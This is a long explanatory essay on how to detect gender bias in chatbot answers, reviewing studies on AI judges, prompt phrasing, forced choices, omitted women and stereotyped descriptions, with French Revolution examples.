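An early version of the OpenAI test shows why judges shouldn't see the gender cue. When the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the labels, although the two verdicts can't both be right. Hiding the labels reduced the problem.

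Agreement with a crowd's average also means less than it seems to, because the members of the crowd may disagree with one another. Kumar, Sahay and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Biases*, found this in an early attempt to use GPT-4o as a judge of gender bias. They had a language model write provocative statements, such as that men are much better at managing finances, and then swap the gender. Six chatbots replied to both versions. Three crowd workers rated each sampled reply, and their agreement ranged from 0.01 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. If people agree so little about what counts as bias, the claim that a chatbot judges bias as people do can only mean that it matches their average or majority view.

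The workers also judged whether the two replies in a pair conveyed substantially different ideas. The share that did ranged from 5% for GPT-4 to 26% for the small Llama 2 7B. All six chatbots are now long out of date. The percentages also don't estimate how often replies would differ in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs on which their automatic measures disagreed.

In a study by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the bias of replies from six models on a scale from 0 to 5. Mistral 7B had the highest average, 0.88, and its average was the same for prompts about women as for prompts about men. Someone who compared only these two averages would have concluded that the model with the most biased replies had no gender bias.

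### Changing the wording instead of the name

A chatbot might pick up on a user's gender from more than their name. Women and men may also phrase requests differently or ask about different things, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names can't detect bias arising from these differences. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, tested the effect of phrasing.

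One study used 427 real requests for workplace texts (200 emails, 200 job applications and 27 resignation letters). GPT-4 rewrote each request twice. One version had more of the features that linguists have found more often in women's English, including hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and "we" in place of "I". The other was more direct. For example, a request to improve a sailing instructor's cover letter became a suggestion that "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up" the letter in the first version, and a plain instruction to compose one in the second. Four models, all now old, then answered the rewritten requests: GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model.

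The answers to the woman-associated wording tended to be easier to read and to use shorter words, though not in every model or type of text. GPT-4's emails and job applications were also less formal. The measured differences are small, although Van Koevering and Field call the effects large. GPT-4's job applications required about 13.7 years of schooling to read after the direct requests and 13.2 to 13.4 years after the others. For emails, the figures were 9.9 and 9.6. Few recipients would notice such a small gap in a single email, though it could add up for someone who uses a chatbot for all their correspondence.

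The researchers also told GPT-4 to sign each text with a common woman's or man's name. The name had no significant effect on length, complexity or readability. This fits the very low rates in the OpenAI study. A test based on names alone could therefore find no bias in a chatbot whose answers change with the user's phrasing.

It is less certain that the chatbots were responding to gender. Van Koevering and Field checked whether they were just echoing the style of the request and found that its complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the answers. The answers to the woman-associated requests weren't more polite either, although those requests contained far more polite expressions. But the two versions of a request also differed in other ways. Three raters scored the direct versions at 4.33 out of 5 for realism and the woman-associated versions at 3.35, so some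 of the effect may come from unnatural prompts. In one example from the paper, the reply to the request to write an email "together" opened with an offer of help and some advice on structure. If the measurements included such remarks, part of the difference lies in the conversation around the email and not in the email itself.

The two prompts in a counterfactual pair should differ only in the gender cue. Changing a name meets this condition fairly well, but changing a whole way of writing can't, because hedges and proposals to work together also change what the prompt means. The safest interpretation is that these chatbots wrote slightly simpler texts for anyone who asked in this way, and that women may be affected more often because they use such phrasing more on average.

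The study's results from an AI judge need careful reading. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Van Koevering as saying that the AI preferred the output from the man-associated prompts "most of the time" when asked which text seemed more authoritative and competent. In the paper, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of texts, all written by GPT-4. On competence, it chose the text from the direct request 25 times and the other text 11 times, rated 67 pairs as ties, and gave two unusable verdicts. The direct request won 69% of the decided cases but only about a quarter of all cases. It also won fewer than half of the comparisons on seniority, intelligence and power. Van Koevering and Field describe this part of the study as incomplete and preliminary.

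On a comparison site, both models receive the same words, so the visitor's phrasing can't explain why Model B names Olympe de Gouges and Model A doesn't. The phrasing could still affect both answers, for example by making both simpler. Anyone who repeats the Revolution question on another day should copy the original wording, including the "please".

### Making the model choose between a woman and a man

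*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model shows more bias when it has to choose between groups than when it judges each one separately. In the simplest example, a school is hiring a maths teacher. In the isolated version, the researchers ask in separate prompts whether the school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James, and the model answers yes or no to each. In the forced choice, one prompt names both candidates and the model has to pick one. Neither version mentions the candidates' qualifications, so there is no correct answer.

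The researchers measure the skew with the parity gap:

PG = (1/N) × Σ [P<sub>+</sub>(c) − P<sub>−</sub>(c)]

Here *c* is one test case and *N* is the number of cases. P<sub>+</sub> is the probability that the model favours one target, for example the woman, and P<sub>−</sub> is the probability that it favours the other. In the isolated version, "favours" means the model says yes. A gap of 0 means equal treatment, and a gap of 1 or −1 means the model always favours the same side. If a model says yes to Mary on 90% of runs and to James on 88%, the gap is 0.02. If the same model picks Mary on 75% of runs when it has to choose, the gap is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50. The model then looks neutral in the isolated version but strongly skewed when it has to choose.

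Marcuzzi and colleagues ran their main analysis on ten models with openly published weights and extended it to 19. They adapted existing sets of test questions, generated 25 answers to each prompt and showed the options in both orders, since models may prefer whichever comes first. The table gives the gender gap across the ten main models on five tests. The figures for the isolated version are calculated from the forced-choice gaps and the differences the paper reports.

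| Test | Direction of the forced choices | Gap when judged singly | Gap in forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Towards stereotypes | 0.23–0.46 | 0.51–0.65 |
| RedditBias | Towards stereotypes | 0.02–0.16 | 0.51–0.82 |
| BBQ | Towards stereotypes | 0.00–0.04 | 0.06–0.34 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Women get the advantage | 0.00–0.05 | 0.03–0.77 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Men get the blame for toxic statements | 0.15–1.00 | 0.45–0.99 |

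On RedditBias, BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, the models were close to neutral when they judged one person or statement at a time, and most were clearly skewed when they had to choose. StereoSet and the toxicity test don't fit this pattern as well. Many models already attributed toxic statements mostly to men when the question concerned only one gender, so forcing them to choose added little skew.

The skew often favoured women. In DiscrimEvalGen, the model reads about a situation and chooses who should benefit. Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.77, meaning it chose the woman almost nine times out of ten, while Qwen 3.6 35B was nearly even, with a gap of 0.03. The results for toxic statements were also unfavourable to men. The study therefore doesn't prove that chatbots discriminate against women whenever they have to choose. However, the same models followed gender stereotypes on other tests, including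 stereotypes about women.

The size of the gap between the forced choice and the separate judgements depends on several conditions. The two no longer differed significantly when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer. For example, if the textbook needs a portrait of whoever wrote the Declaration of the Rights of Woman, a model that can identify that person doesn't need to rely on gender.

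Instructions to reason step by step made the gaps much larger. Without them, Llama 3.1's gap in favour of women fell from 0.77 to 0.24. On RedditBias, the gap for a DeepSeek model built on Llama fell from 0.82 to 0.05. The main results therefore apply mostly to models that reason before they choose, as many chatbots now do.

The researchers also let the models decline to choose. On BBQ, the models declined at least 80% of the time, and on DiscrimEvalGen, Llama 3.1 declined in 92% of cases. On StereoSet, the models declined at most 20% of the time. When models did choose, their choices were often still skewed, and Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that a high refusal rate is not evidence of fairness. That is a sound warning for researchers, but for users it matters just as much that the models usually declined on BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, since a preference can't do harm when the model doesn't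 choose.

Asking for a random choice helped only some models. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 still had a gap of 0.72 in favour of women, where truly random choices would give a gap near zero. Larger models tended to be more skewed in forced choices on StereoSet, RedditBias and DiscrimEvalGen. The tests were all in English and included no closed commercial models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

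### Why forced choice doesn't tell us about readers

In the forced choice, the model sees both the woman and the man, and this changes what it does. On a comparison site, Model A writes its list of revolutionaries without seeing Model B's, so putting the lists side by side afterwards can only affect what the reader notices. The fact that bias shows up when models compare two groups therefore doesn't mean it will show up better when people compare two answers.

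Marcuzzi and colleagues tested no readers, so their results can't show whether people notice more bias when they compare two answers than when they read one. A second list may reveal a gap in the first, but it could also make readers less critical. If Model A names no women and Model B names one, Model B's list may seem generous even though a sound baseline would be four.

Testing this would require a different experiment. Researchers could take answers about the Revolution, use a baseline to establish which women are missing, and randomly assign people to read either one answer or two. Everyone would then list who they thought was missing from a particular answer. If the people who saw two answers found more of the missing women without adding more names that don't belong, side-by-side reading would have helped.

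The forced-choice results are more relevant when a chatbot replaces the reader as judge, because a chatbot that has to say which of two answers is more sexist is itself making a forced choice. If the answers hardly differ, its own leanings may determine which one it picks. The judges in the OpenAI and Johns Hopkins studies could say that there was no harmful stereotype or that two texts were tied. As with human judges, asking about each list separately is safer still.

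## Omission: when women are missing from an answer

An answer omits women when, according to a stated baseline, they should appear and they don't. Every answer about the French Revolution leaves out millions of people, so a missing name is a fault only if there was a reason to expect that name. The reason has to come from outside the answer, and choosing it is the hardest part of looking for omissions.

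### Missing compared with what?

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure, a slightly broader notion than omission, as playing something down or leaving it out. The paper reviews how researchers in computing, linguistics, sociology, law and other fields use the term, and identifies six things that anyone alleging erasure has to specify. The table applies them to Model A's list of five male revolutionaries.

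| What to specify | In the Revolution example |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what is missing | Women who shaped events |
| Object of analysis: where they are missing | Model A's list |
| Base knowledge: what the answer should reflect | What historians know about the Revolution |
| Background conditions: the harmful pattern the answer may repeat | The habit of writing political history without women |
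| Alternative: an answer that repeats the pattern less | A list that includes Olympe de Gouges |
| De-emphasis: how the answer differs from the alternative | Her name is absent |

The base knowledge depends on the task. If a pupil pastes in a textbook chapter that mentions only men and asks for a summary, an all-male summary omits no women, and the fault lies in the chapter. If the same pupil asks an open question, the answer should draw on everything the model has learned.

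An answer can de-emphasize women even when it doesn't list names. A reader of "A crowd marched on Versailles in October 1789" wouldn't learn that market women led the march, even though the sentence doesn't replace them with men. Liu, Goel and colleagues give a similar example of a news summary that says a man died in an "officer-involved shooting". A better summary would say that police officers shot him.

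Liu, Goel and colleagues also looked at nine papers on erasure by language models and found that few spelled out what a better output would be. One paper measured how often a model completes "I am from" with a given country, then compared that rate with the country's share of the world's English speakers. They object that it is unclear why the two should match. The same objection applies to counting the women in a chatbot's answer and comparing the result with a percentage chosen for convenience.

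### Four possible baselines

A baseline can be a share, such as "30% of the people named should be women", or a list of particular people, such as Olympe de Gouges and Madame Roland. A list takes more work to draw up, but it shows who is missing and which names don't belong.

The simplest baseline is equal numbers. It suits questions that no fact can settle, such as a request to name an invented character. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four models in Persian and English to name imaginary people, each described only by a field of study, a job, a sport or a colour they liked. They measured the skew with an index:

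skew = (1/N) × Σ |2p<sub>i</sub> − 1|

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of female names in category *i*, for example engineering, and N is the number of categories. An even split scores 0, while all women or all men scores 1. In Persian, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no female names for engineering and technology, so it scored 1 there. But Kalhor and Bahrak also cite a UNESCO figure that women make up about 70% of engineering and STEM graduates in Iran. A model that matched this figure would score |1.4 − 1|, or 0.4, which is worse than the score for an even split. An even split can therefore include too few women for a field as well as too many.

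When a complete record exists, the best baseline is the people who were involved. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) used a similar baseline. It had models select references from candidate pools of known make-up, and found that they favoured male authors across a wide range of pools. For the Revolution, historians know who sat in the National Convention, but no register lists everyone who marched, printed, petitioned or spied. *Synthetic History* (2025), a test of image generators, couldn't reliably establish who did what across so many cultures and periods. It used a language model's estimates instead, and warned that these inherit the model's own biases. An omission may then go undetected because both models make it.

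Encyclopedia biographies are easier to count. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) links famous people to their occupations, birthplaces and dates. *Interactions of cultures and top people of Wikipedia* (2014) ranked the top 100 historical figures in each of 24 language editions. Men dominated the rankings in most editions, although the share of women grew towards the present. The share also depended on the ranking method, and for the twentieth century one method included more women than another because it favoured singers and artists. An encyclopedia is also a weak check on chatbots because they learn from it, and a model that copied every gap in Wikipedia would pass.

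The best baseline for a question of selection, such as who the main actors of the Revolution were, is the people current historians discuss, because historians weigh importance and have to defend their choices. But those choices change. Historians writing general histories in the mid-twentieth century paid little attention to Olympe de Gouges, and historians of women did much to revive interest in her in the 1980s. Historians also disagree with each other, and a book on women in the Revolution will name many more women than a book on the Convention. Two or three recent general histories are therefore a more reliable baseline than any single book.

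### When the record itself is biased

All of these baselines except equal numbers rely on records that may undercount women. In the history of science, the systematic failure to recognise women's achievements is called the Matilda effect. *Female participation in science in the past 125 years* (2026) describes an experiment in which scholars rated identical abstracts as better science when they carried a man's name, particularly on topics associated with men. If judgements like these affect who gets cited and promoted, later lists of notable scientists will include fewer women than their work deserved.

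A record can contain few women for two reasons. Sometimes laws and customs kept women from acting, as when they barred women from the Convention, and a correct answer has to reflect that. In other cases women did act, but nobody wrote down their names or gave them credit, and an answer that follows the record repeats the omission. No list of names can include most of the market women who marched on Versailles, so a baseline for the Revolution should contain events and groups as well as individuals.

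### Hard cases

All fifty-six signers of the United States Declaration of Independence were men, so a chatbot that lists only men as signers has not omitted any women. A baseline of equal numbers would count this correct answer as biased, and a model could meet it only by inventing signers. Women were unjustly excluded from the Continental Congress, but the answer accurately reports who signed. An answer about how the document reached the public, however, is incomplete if it leaves out Mary Katherine Goddard, who printed the first copies to carry the signers' names.

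The question "Who were the main actors of the French Revolution?" has no fixed list of correct answers, so whether a model names too few women depends on the baseline. If the baseline is equal numbers of women and men, both models fall short, since even Model B names only two women among seven people. If the baseline is the share of women among officeholders, neither falls short. A reader might instead consult recent histories and settle on four women: Olympe de Gouges, Madame Roland, Charlotte Corday and Théroigne de Méricourt. Model B names one of these four, since its other woman, Marie-Antoinette, isn't on the reader's list, and Model A names none.

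Even so, a list of five names can't include everyone. To fault Model A, the reader has to argue that at least one of these women mattered more than the least important man it named, or that the five names together give a false picture of who took part. Historians could reasonably disagree. Asking for twenty names makes the judgement easier because the list has room for more people. If it includes minor deputies but still leaves out the four women, lack of space is a weak explanation for their absence.

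One all-male list of five names is weak evidence of bias when few of the people who could be named are women. If a model picked five names at random from a pool in which 10% were women, the list would be all male 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, of the time. With 30% women in the pool, the figure would be 17%, and with 50% it would be 3%. Models also favour the most famous people rather than picking at random, and the five most famous can all be men even when a tenth of the notable people were women.

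An answer that always adds the same famous woman is harder to catch. Suppose that over twenty runs, Model C names five men and Olympe de Gouges every time. Model D also names five men and one woman, but across its runs all four women on the reader's list appear. Both models name at least one woman in every answer, and women make up 17% of the people in both. The difference shows only when the reader counts how many of the expected women ever turn up:

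coverage = expected women named at least once / all expected women

Model C's coverage is 1/4 and Model D's is 4/4. A pupil who asks either model once will read about one woman. But if thirty pupils in a class each ask Model C, they will all read about the same woman and probably conclude that she was an exception.

### Why a gap is hard to see

People and animals learn more easily from something present than from something absent, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In experiments around 1970, pigeons readily learned to peck at a lit key with a small extra mark, but they struggled when the key without the mark was the right one. Adults in later experiments had similar trouble finding a rule that depended on a missing symbol. Readers of an all-male list face the harder task, because they have to notice that women are absent. A pupil could read ten such lists and notice how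 often Robespierre comes up, but miss that no women do.

It is also hard to judge a quantity without a comparison. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee published an experiment on second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more money for the intact dictionary, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that it is half of 20,000. Judging an option by itself is called separate evaluation, and judging options side by side is called joint evaluation.

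An answer that lists five people, none of them women, may seem unremarkable until the reader sees another that lists seven people, two of them women. Readers can judge layout and tone without a second answer. Joint evaluation should therefore help most with features that a reader of one answer would overlook, such as the number of women.

The dictionary analogy is imperfect because Hsee's participants saw the number of entries stated for both books, whereas a reader of two chatbot answers has to match up the names, often in long texts that differ in many other ways. The order of reading may also matter. A reader who has already seen Olympe de Gouges in Model B's answer may notice that Model A's answer leaves her out, but may see her as an extra if they read Model A's answer first.

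The chatbot studies below don't test any of this, because they count names, countries or pronouns and don't ask readers what they noticed. The evidence for side-by-side reading as a way to find missing women therefore comes from experiments with other material, such as these dictionaries and the half-articles that Gehlbach and colleagues gave their participants.

### Models know women they don't mention

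Evidence on factual questions suggests that models often have the relevant information but select something else, so a model might leave women out even when it has learned about them.

Biester (2025), in *Sports and Women's Sports*, tested this on Olympic results from 1988 to 2021. The baseline is unusually clear because each of the 169 men's team events in the test had a women's counterpart. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, answered two versions of each question. One asked, for example, who won the medals in the women's rowing eights in 2012, and the other was the same but didn't mention gender.

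When the question stated the gender, the models were about equally accurate on women's and men's events. The largest difference was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, in favour of women's events, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

When the question didn't state the gender, the models leaned towards the men's results. Biester scored an answer 1 if it explicitly gave only the men's medallists, −1 if it gave only the women's and 0 if it gave both. The average is the share of men-only answers minus the share of women-only answers. It was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for GPT-4o mini, while the two Llama models showed no significant lean. These scores are fairly low, but many answers didn't specify the men's or women's event. For these, Biester checked whether the countries listed matched the men's or the women's results better. GPT-4o's answers matched the men's results better by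 0.28 on the accuracy scale, and Llama 3.1 70B's by 0.29.

Readers find it harder to correct an answer that gives only the men's result without labelling it. Someone who asks about the rowing eights at the 2012 Olympics and reads "Germany, Canada and Great Britain" has the men's result. The answer doesn't show that there was also a women's race, which the United States won. If a second chatbot gives both results, the omission in the first answer becomes obvious.

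The lean varied widely between sports. On the same scale from −1 to 1, averaged over all six models, fencing scored 0.43, swimming 0.36, volleyball close to zero, and artistic gymnastics −0.32, in favour of women. Biester suggests that media coverage and stars such as Simone Biles may explain this. The study didn't test that explanation, but the gymnastics result shows that the models don't favour men in every sport. A model that overlooks women in one subject may not do so in another, so a test on the Revolution can't replace a test on the history of medicine.

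### Famous people in French

In French, the question itself can carry gender. The masculine plural *auteurs* means male authors, but by convention it also covers authors of any gender. Ducel, Sato and colleagues, in *L’écriture inclusive dans les invites des modèles de langue*, a paper from the 2026 TALN conference on language processing, tested whether models treat it as neutral. They asked five models for five names of authors, singers and people in 47 other roles. Each role appeared in six grammatical forms and with three different verbs, and the models answered every prompt ten times:

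49 roles × 6 forms × 3 verbs × 10 runs × 5 models = 44,100 texts

Software then found the names in each text and looked up each person's gender in Wikidata, a public database. The table gives the lowest and highest share of women across the five models.

| Form of the noun | Example | Women among the people named |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | *auteurs* | 10–20% |
| Both, masculine first | *auteurs et autrices* | 28–34% |
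| Both, feminine first | *autrices et auteurs* | 37–50% |
| Contracted | *auteur·rices* | 21–81% |
| Contracted, with an x for non-binary people | *auteur·rice·x·s* | 19–66% |
| Feminine | *autrices* | 64–89% |

In every model, masculine prompts produced far fewer women than prompts that mention both men and women, which suggests that the models did not read the masculine as neutral. The models and the roles stay the same and only the wording changes, so the comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how many famous authors ought to be women. It also shows that the models could name more women than they did in reply to the masculine prompts.

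The contracted forms had much less predictable effects. With *auteur·rices* and similar words, 81% of the people Mistral named were women, compared with 21% for CroissantLLM, a French-English model. Mistral splits these unusual words into more tokens than CroissantLLM does. Ducel, Sato and colleagues suspect this contributes to the difference but haven't established a link.

The study tested only five small models, which the team chose in March 2025. Each has no more than about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The large chatbots that most people use now may react less strongly to wording, or differently. The researchers also had to exclude 20% of the names because they were missing, unreadable or impossible to link to a gender. The feminine prompts and those with an x produced the fewest famous people, so their percentages are based on fewer names. The researchers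 asked for celebrities of any period, so only some of the answers concern history.

The finding still matters for the Revolution question. In English, "main actors" is gender-neutral, but a French pupil would normally write *les principaux acteurs*, which is masculine. Both models on compar:IA receive this wording, which could push both answers towards men.

### What fame does to recall

An older study helps explain why a few women appear so often. *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons* (Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on who had won each Nobel Prize since 1901, who had won the Oscars for best actor and actress, and who had founded certain start-ups. Both models are long out of date, so the error rates are only of historical interest. The table shows how often the models failed to name the right person at the least random setting.

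| List | GPT-3.5: women | GPT-3.5: men | GPT-4: women | GPT-4: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Start-up founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |

Both models recalled women better than men among Nobel laureates, although only about 5% of laureates were women. Rhue and colleagues suggest that fame explains this. Female laureates had on average 260% more Google search results than male laureates, whereas actresses had 17% fewer than actors, and GPT-3.5 recalled them less well. The few women recorded as great scientists are exceptionally well known, which makes them easy for a model to retrieve.

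A model can name a famous woman too readily. When GPT-4 gave a wrong name for a physics prize, the only woman it named was Marie Curie, who did win the prize, but in 1903. Repeating her name raised the share of women among the wrong names above their share among real physics laureates. Anyone who measured only the share of women would have counted these errors in the model's favour.

The start-up founders show the opposite pattern. Both models had little information about these people and often guessed. In law and policy, women were more than half of the founders on the list but only about 20% of the names the models gave. A model may name a woman too often when it has a lot of information about her, but default to men when it has to guess. An obscure woman of the Revolution, such as Pauline Léon, who co-founded a women's political club in 1793, is therefore more likely to be left out than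 to be named too often.

### Fiction: the missing female animals

In fiction, there is no record of who should appear. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), the study behind the report on animal stories mentioned earlier, had six models continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere. The researchers varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store), which gave 23,800 stories. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier survey in which 1,327 people had completed nearly the same story, always with the river as the destination.

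| Author of the stories | Female | Male | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Six models, river | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| Six models, all destinations | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all destinations | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.1, all destinations | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Medium, all destinations | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. However, they compared the models' stories for all four destinations with a survey of people that used only one, the river. For the river alone, people wrote a female character just under five times as often as the models, which is still a very large difference. More than half of the female characters in the models' stories were cats, including all nine of Mistral's.

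When people gave the animal a gender, they made it female only a quarter of the time. Compared with an equal split, both the people and the models chose female too rarely, but if the people's answers are the baseline, only the models did. The people were volunteers who found the survey through an online magazine, so other groups of writers might have set a different baseline.

The models mostly avoided gender by using "it" or repeating "the pig". Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encourage this to prevent bias, but argue that it can hide women, because the characters who do get a gender are nearly all male. A history answer can have a similar effect if it refers to the market women as "the people of Paris" but names Lafayette, who followed them to Versailles with the National Guard.

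The percentages themselves don't apply to history. A bear in a story has no true gender, so a model could meet a baseline of equal numbers by choosing at random. Choosing at random in an answer about history would produce errors, such as listing women among the signers of the Declaration of Independence, who were all men.

### Evidence on historical prompts

*One world, one opinion?* (Goethals and Rhue, 2024) provides the closest evidence on historical figures. Goethals and Rhue asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B questions such as "Who is the greatest leader?" in ten languages. With fifteen roles, five adjectives and five runs of each prompt, they collected 11,250 answers, or 750 per role. They studied whether a few superstars dominate the answers and didn't analyse gender, but they list the ten most frequent names for each role.

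For leader, political figure, military leader and person, the ten most frequent names are all men's. The tenth military leader, George Washington, appeared in 11% of the answers, so no woman can have appeared in more than that. For person, the limit is 26%. Marie Curie was the most frequent chemist, appearing in 68% of the answers, and the only woman in the top ten for both physicist and medical researcher. The models behaved somewhat like the invented Model C, in that one woman appeared in place of many.

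Whether this counts as omission again depends on the baseline. Few women commanded armies, so a male top ten is easy to defend for military leaders, but it is harder to defend for "the most influential person" because that question doesn't favour generals or kings. Translation may also explain part of the skew. GPT-4o translated the prompts and may well have used masculine nouns in French or Spanish, which led to more men in the answers in the study by Ducel, Sato and colleagues. All three models are now old, and current ones could give different lists.

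Answer length affects comparisons between models. Claude 3 Opus named 8.6 people per answer on average, and Llama 3.1 named 3.8. If both models ranked the same woman sixth, she would usually appear in Claude's answer but not in Llama's. Asking both models for the same number of names would make their selections easier to compare.

Other research on historical prompts has looked at nations and languages. *Same question, different history* (2026) tested eleven models in twelve languages on 21 disputes over who invented something. The models usually acknowledged that the credit was disputed, but they left out rival claimants more often when one English-speaking claimant dominated. Claimants from elsewhere fared better when the question was in their own language. This is omission in the same sense as with women, since the baseline is a known list of rivals. The method would transfer easily to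 discoveries claimed for both a woman and a man.

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that even leading models gave highly variable answers when the researchers repeated a question, and that answers differed between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian. A woman missing from one answer about a disputed event may therefore appear in the next. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) covers 500 events in 45 countries and regions, but it pairs factual accounts with documented distortions, such as state propaganda, and doesn't test whether women appear.

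The Compar:IA teaching guide by Pôle IA RAIDF, an AI team in the Paris region's education authority, proposes comparing answers to judge their relevance and offers no results on history or gender. Researchers could look for such results in the conversations Compar:IA publishes. They could pick out the prompts about history, draw up a baseline for each and check both answers against it, without relying on whether the visitor who voted had noticed that anyone was missing.

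## Stereotype: how women and men are described

An answer can name every woman on a reader's list and still describe them in clichés. A stereotype in an answer is a role, trait or relation that the text assigns to people because of their gender and not because of the facts. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo et al., 2025) uses a broader definition from psychology, in which a stereotype is an overgeneralized belief about the members of a social group. Beliefs are hard to find in a text, but a reader can check which facts, if any, support a sentence about Madame Roland.

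### Five forms of stereotype

The table gives an invented example of each form, with a plainer sentence about the same person or event.

| Form | Stereotyped sentence | Plainer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Pauline Léon supported the men of the Revolution. | Pauline Léon co-founded a political club. |
| Traits praised | Madame Roland charmed her guests with her warmth. | Madame Roland discussed strategy with the deputies who met at her home. |
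| Relation | Olympe de Gouges, a butcher's daughter and young widow, wrote a Declaration of the Rights of Woman. | Olympe de Gouges, a playwright, wrote a Declaration of the Rights of Woman. |
| Appearance | The beautiful Charlotte Corday stabbed Marat. | Charlotte Corday, who blamed Marat for the Revolution's violence, stabbed him. |
| Who acts | Hunger drove the women of Paris to Versailles. | The women of Paris marched to Versailles and demanded bread. |

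Several of the stereotyped sentences are true, so fact-checking won't catch them. Praise can also carry a stereotype. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) studied reference letters written by ChatGPT and another early model. Its title compliments both people, but only Joseph's compliment suggests that he should lead others.

Describing women through their relationships and appearance is a familiar problem in texts written by people. *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies* (2022) notes that many Wikipedia articles about women contain a lot of information about men, such as their husbands' careers, and that articles on actresses describe looks more often.

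To describe who acts, researchers distinguish agentic from communal language. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) uses a definition in which agentic language shows people speaking assertively, influencing others and starting things, while communal language shows them caring, helping and maintaining relationships. Grammar is a poor guide to the difference. For example, "Hunger drove the women" is an active sentence, but the women don't decide anything.

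An answer can avoid one form of stereotype and contain another. For example, it might present Madame Roland as a political leader but praise only her warmth. A judge who records each form separately will notice this, but it would be lost in a single rating of whether the answer is stereotyped.

### How women are and how they should be

Descriptive stereotypes are beliefs about how women are, for example that they are more emotional than men. Prescriptive stereotypes are beliefs about how women should be, for example that a mother should put her family before politics. Data can show that a descriptive stereotype is false or exaggerated but cannot refute a prescriptive one, because it expresses a norm.

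Prescriptive stereotypes in chatbot answers are easy to miss because chatbots rarely tell women how to behave. The stereotypes are more likely to appear as praise, blame or surprise. In "Despite her political work, she remained a devoted mother", the word "despite" implies that politics and motherhood conflict. Few biographies of Danton, who had children, suggest that his politics conflicted with fatherhood.

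Historical sources are full of such norms. In November 1793, shortly after Olympe de Gouges was guillotined, a Paris newspaper wrote that she had wanted to be a statesman and that the law seemed to have punished her for forgetting the virtues of her sex. An answer that quotes this and names the newspaper gives accurate information about the period. If the answer instead calls her reckless for a woman, without attributing that view to anyone, it presents the norm as fact.

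### The swap test

In the swap test, the reader keeps the facts in a sentence about a woman, imagines a man in the same position, and considers whether the sentence still seems worth writing. "Robespierre, a lawyer's son and lifelong bachelor, joined the Committee of Public Safety" is true, but it's an odd way to introduce him. The sentence that introduces Olympe de Gouges as a daughter and widow should seem equally odd.

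Readers who share a stereotype may not notice it in a description of a woman, so it is better to check how the same answer describes men. Writers on the French Revolution often mention Mirabeau's pockmarked face and Robespierre's powdered hair. If an answer includes these details, a remark about Charlotte Corday's looks is weak evidence of a stereotype.

For invented people, a researcher can swap the gender by changing Claire to Julien in the prompt and running it again. That doesn't work for a real person like Olympe de Gouges, because as a man she could have stood for election and would have had a different life. The closest substitute is a real man who held a similar position, and readers may disagree about who that is.

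### Three hard cases

Madame Roland owed much of her influence to her marriage. Her husband became interior minister in March 1792, and she wrote many of his papers, including a letter to Louis XVI that prompted the king to dismiss him in June. An answer that mentions the marriage passes the swap test, since a man who gained influence through his wife's office would deserve the same explanation. Applying the test to both spouses reveals more. If the answer describes her as the minister's wife but describes him without saying that she wrote his most famous letter, it leaves out how much he depended on her.

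An accurate statement that women could not vote for the Convention passes the test. "Men could not vote for the Convention" is false as a general statement, but the test concerns a man in the same position, and the law also excluded male domestic servants, so the same statement is true of them. The reason given for the exclusion needs more care. When the Convention banned women's political clubs in October 1793, the deputy Amar argued that women's nature made them too excitable for public affairs. An answer should attribute that argument to him, because "The Convention banned the clubs because women were too excitable" presents his prejudice as an explanation.

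A true group average can become a stereotype when an answer applies it to one person. In the late 1780s, about 27% of French brides and 47% of grooms could sign the marriage register. An answer can report these figures, but it shouldn't conclude from them that Pauline Léon was probably illiterate, because she read a petition to the Legislative Assembly in 1792. The swap test also exposes the subtler fault of using these statistics selectively, as when an answer mentions illiteracy only when it discusses women, even though most grooms couldn't sign either.

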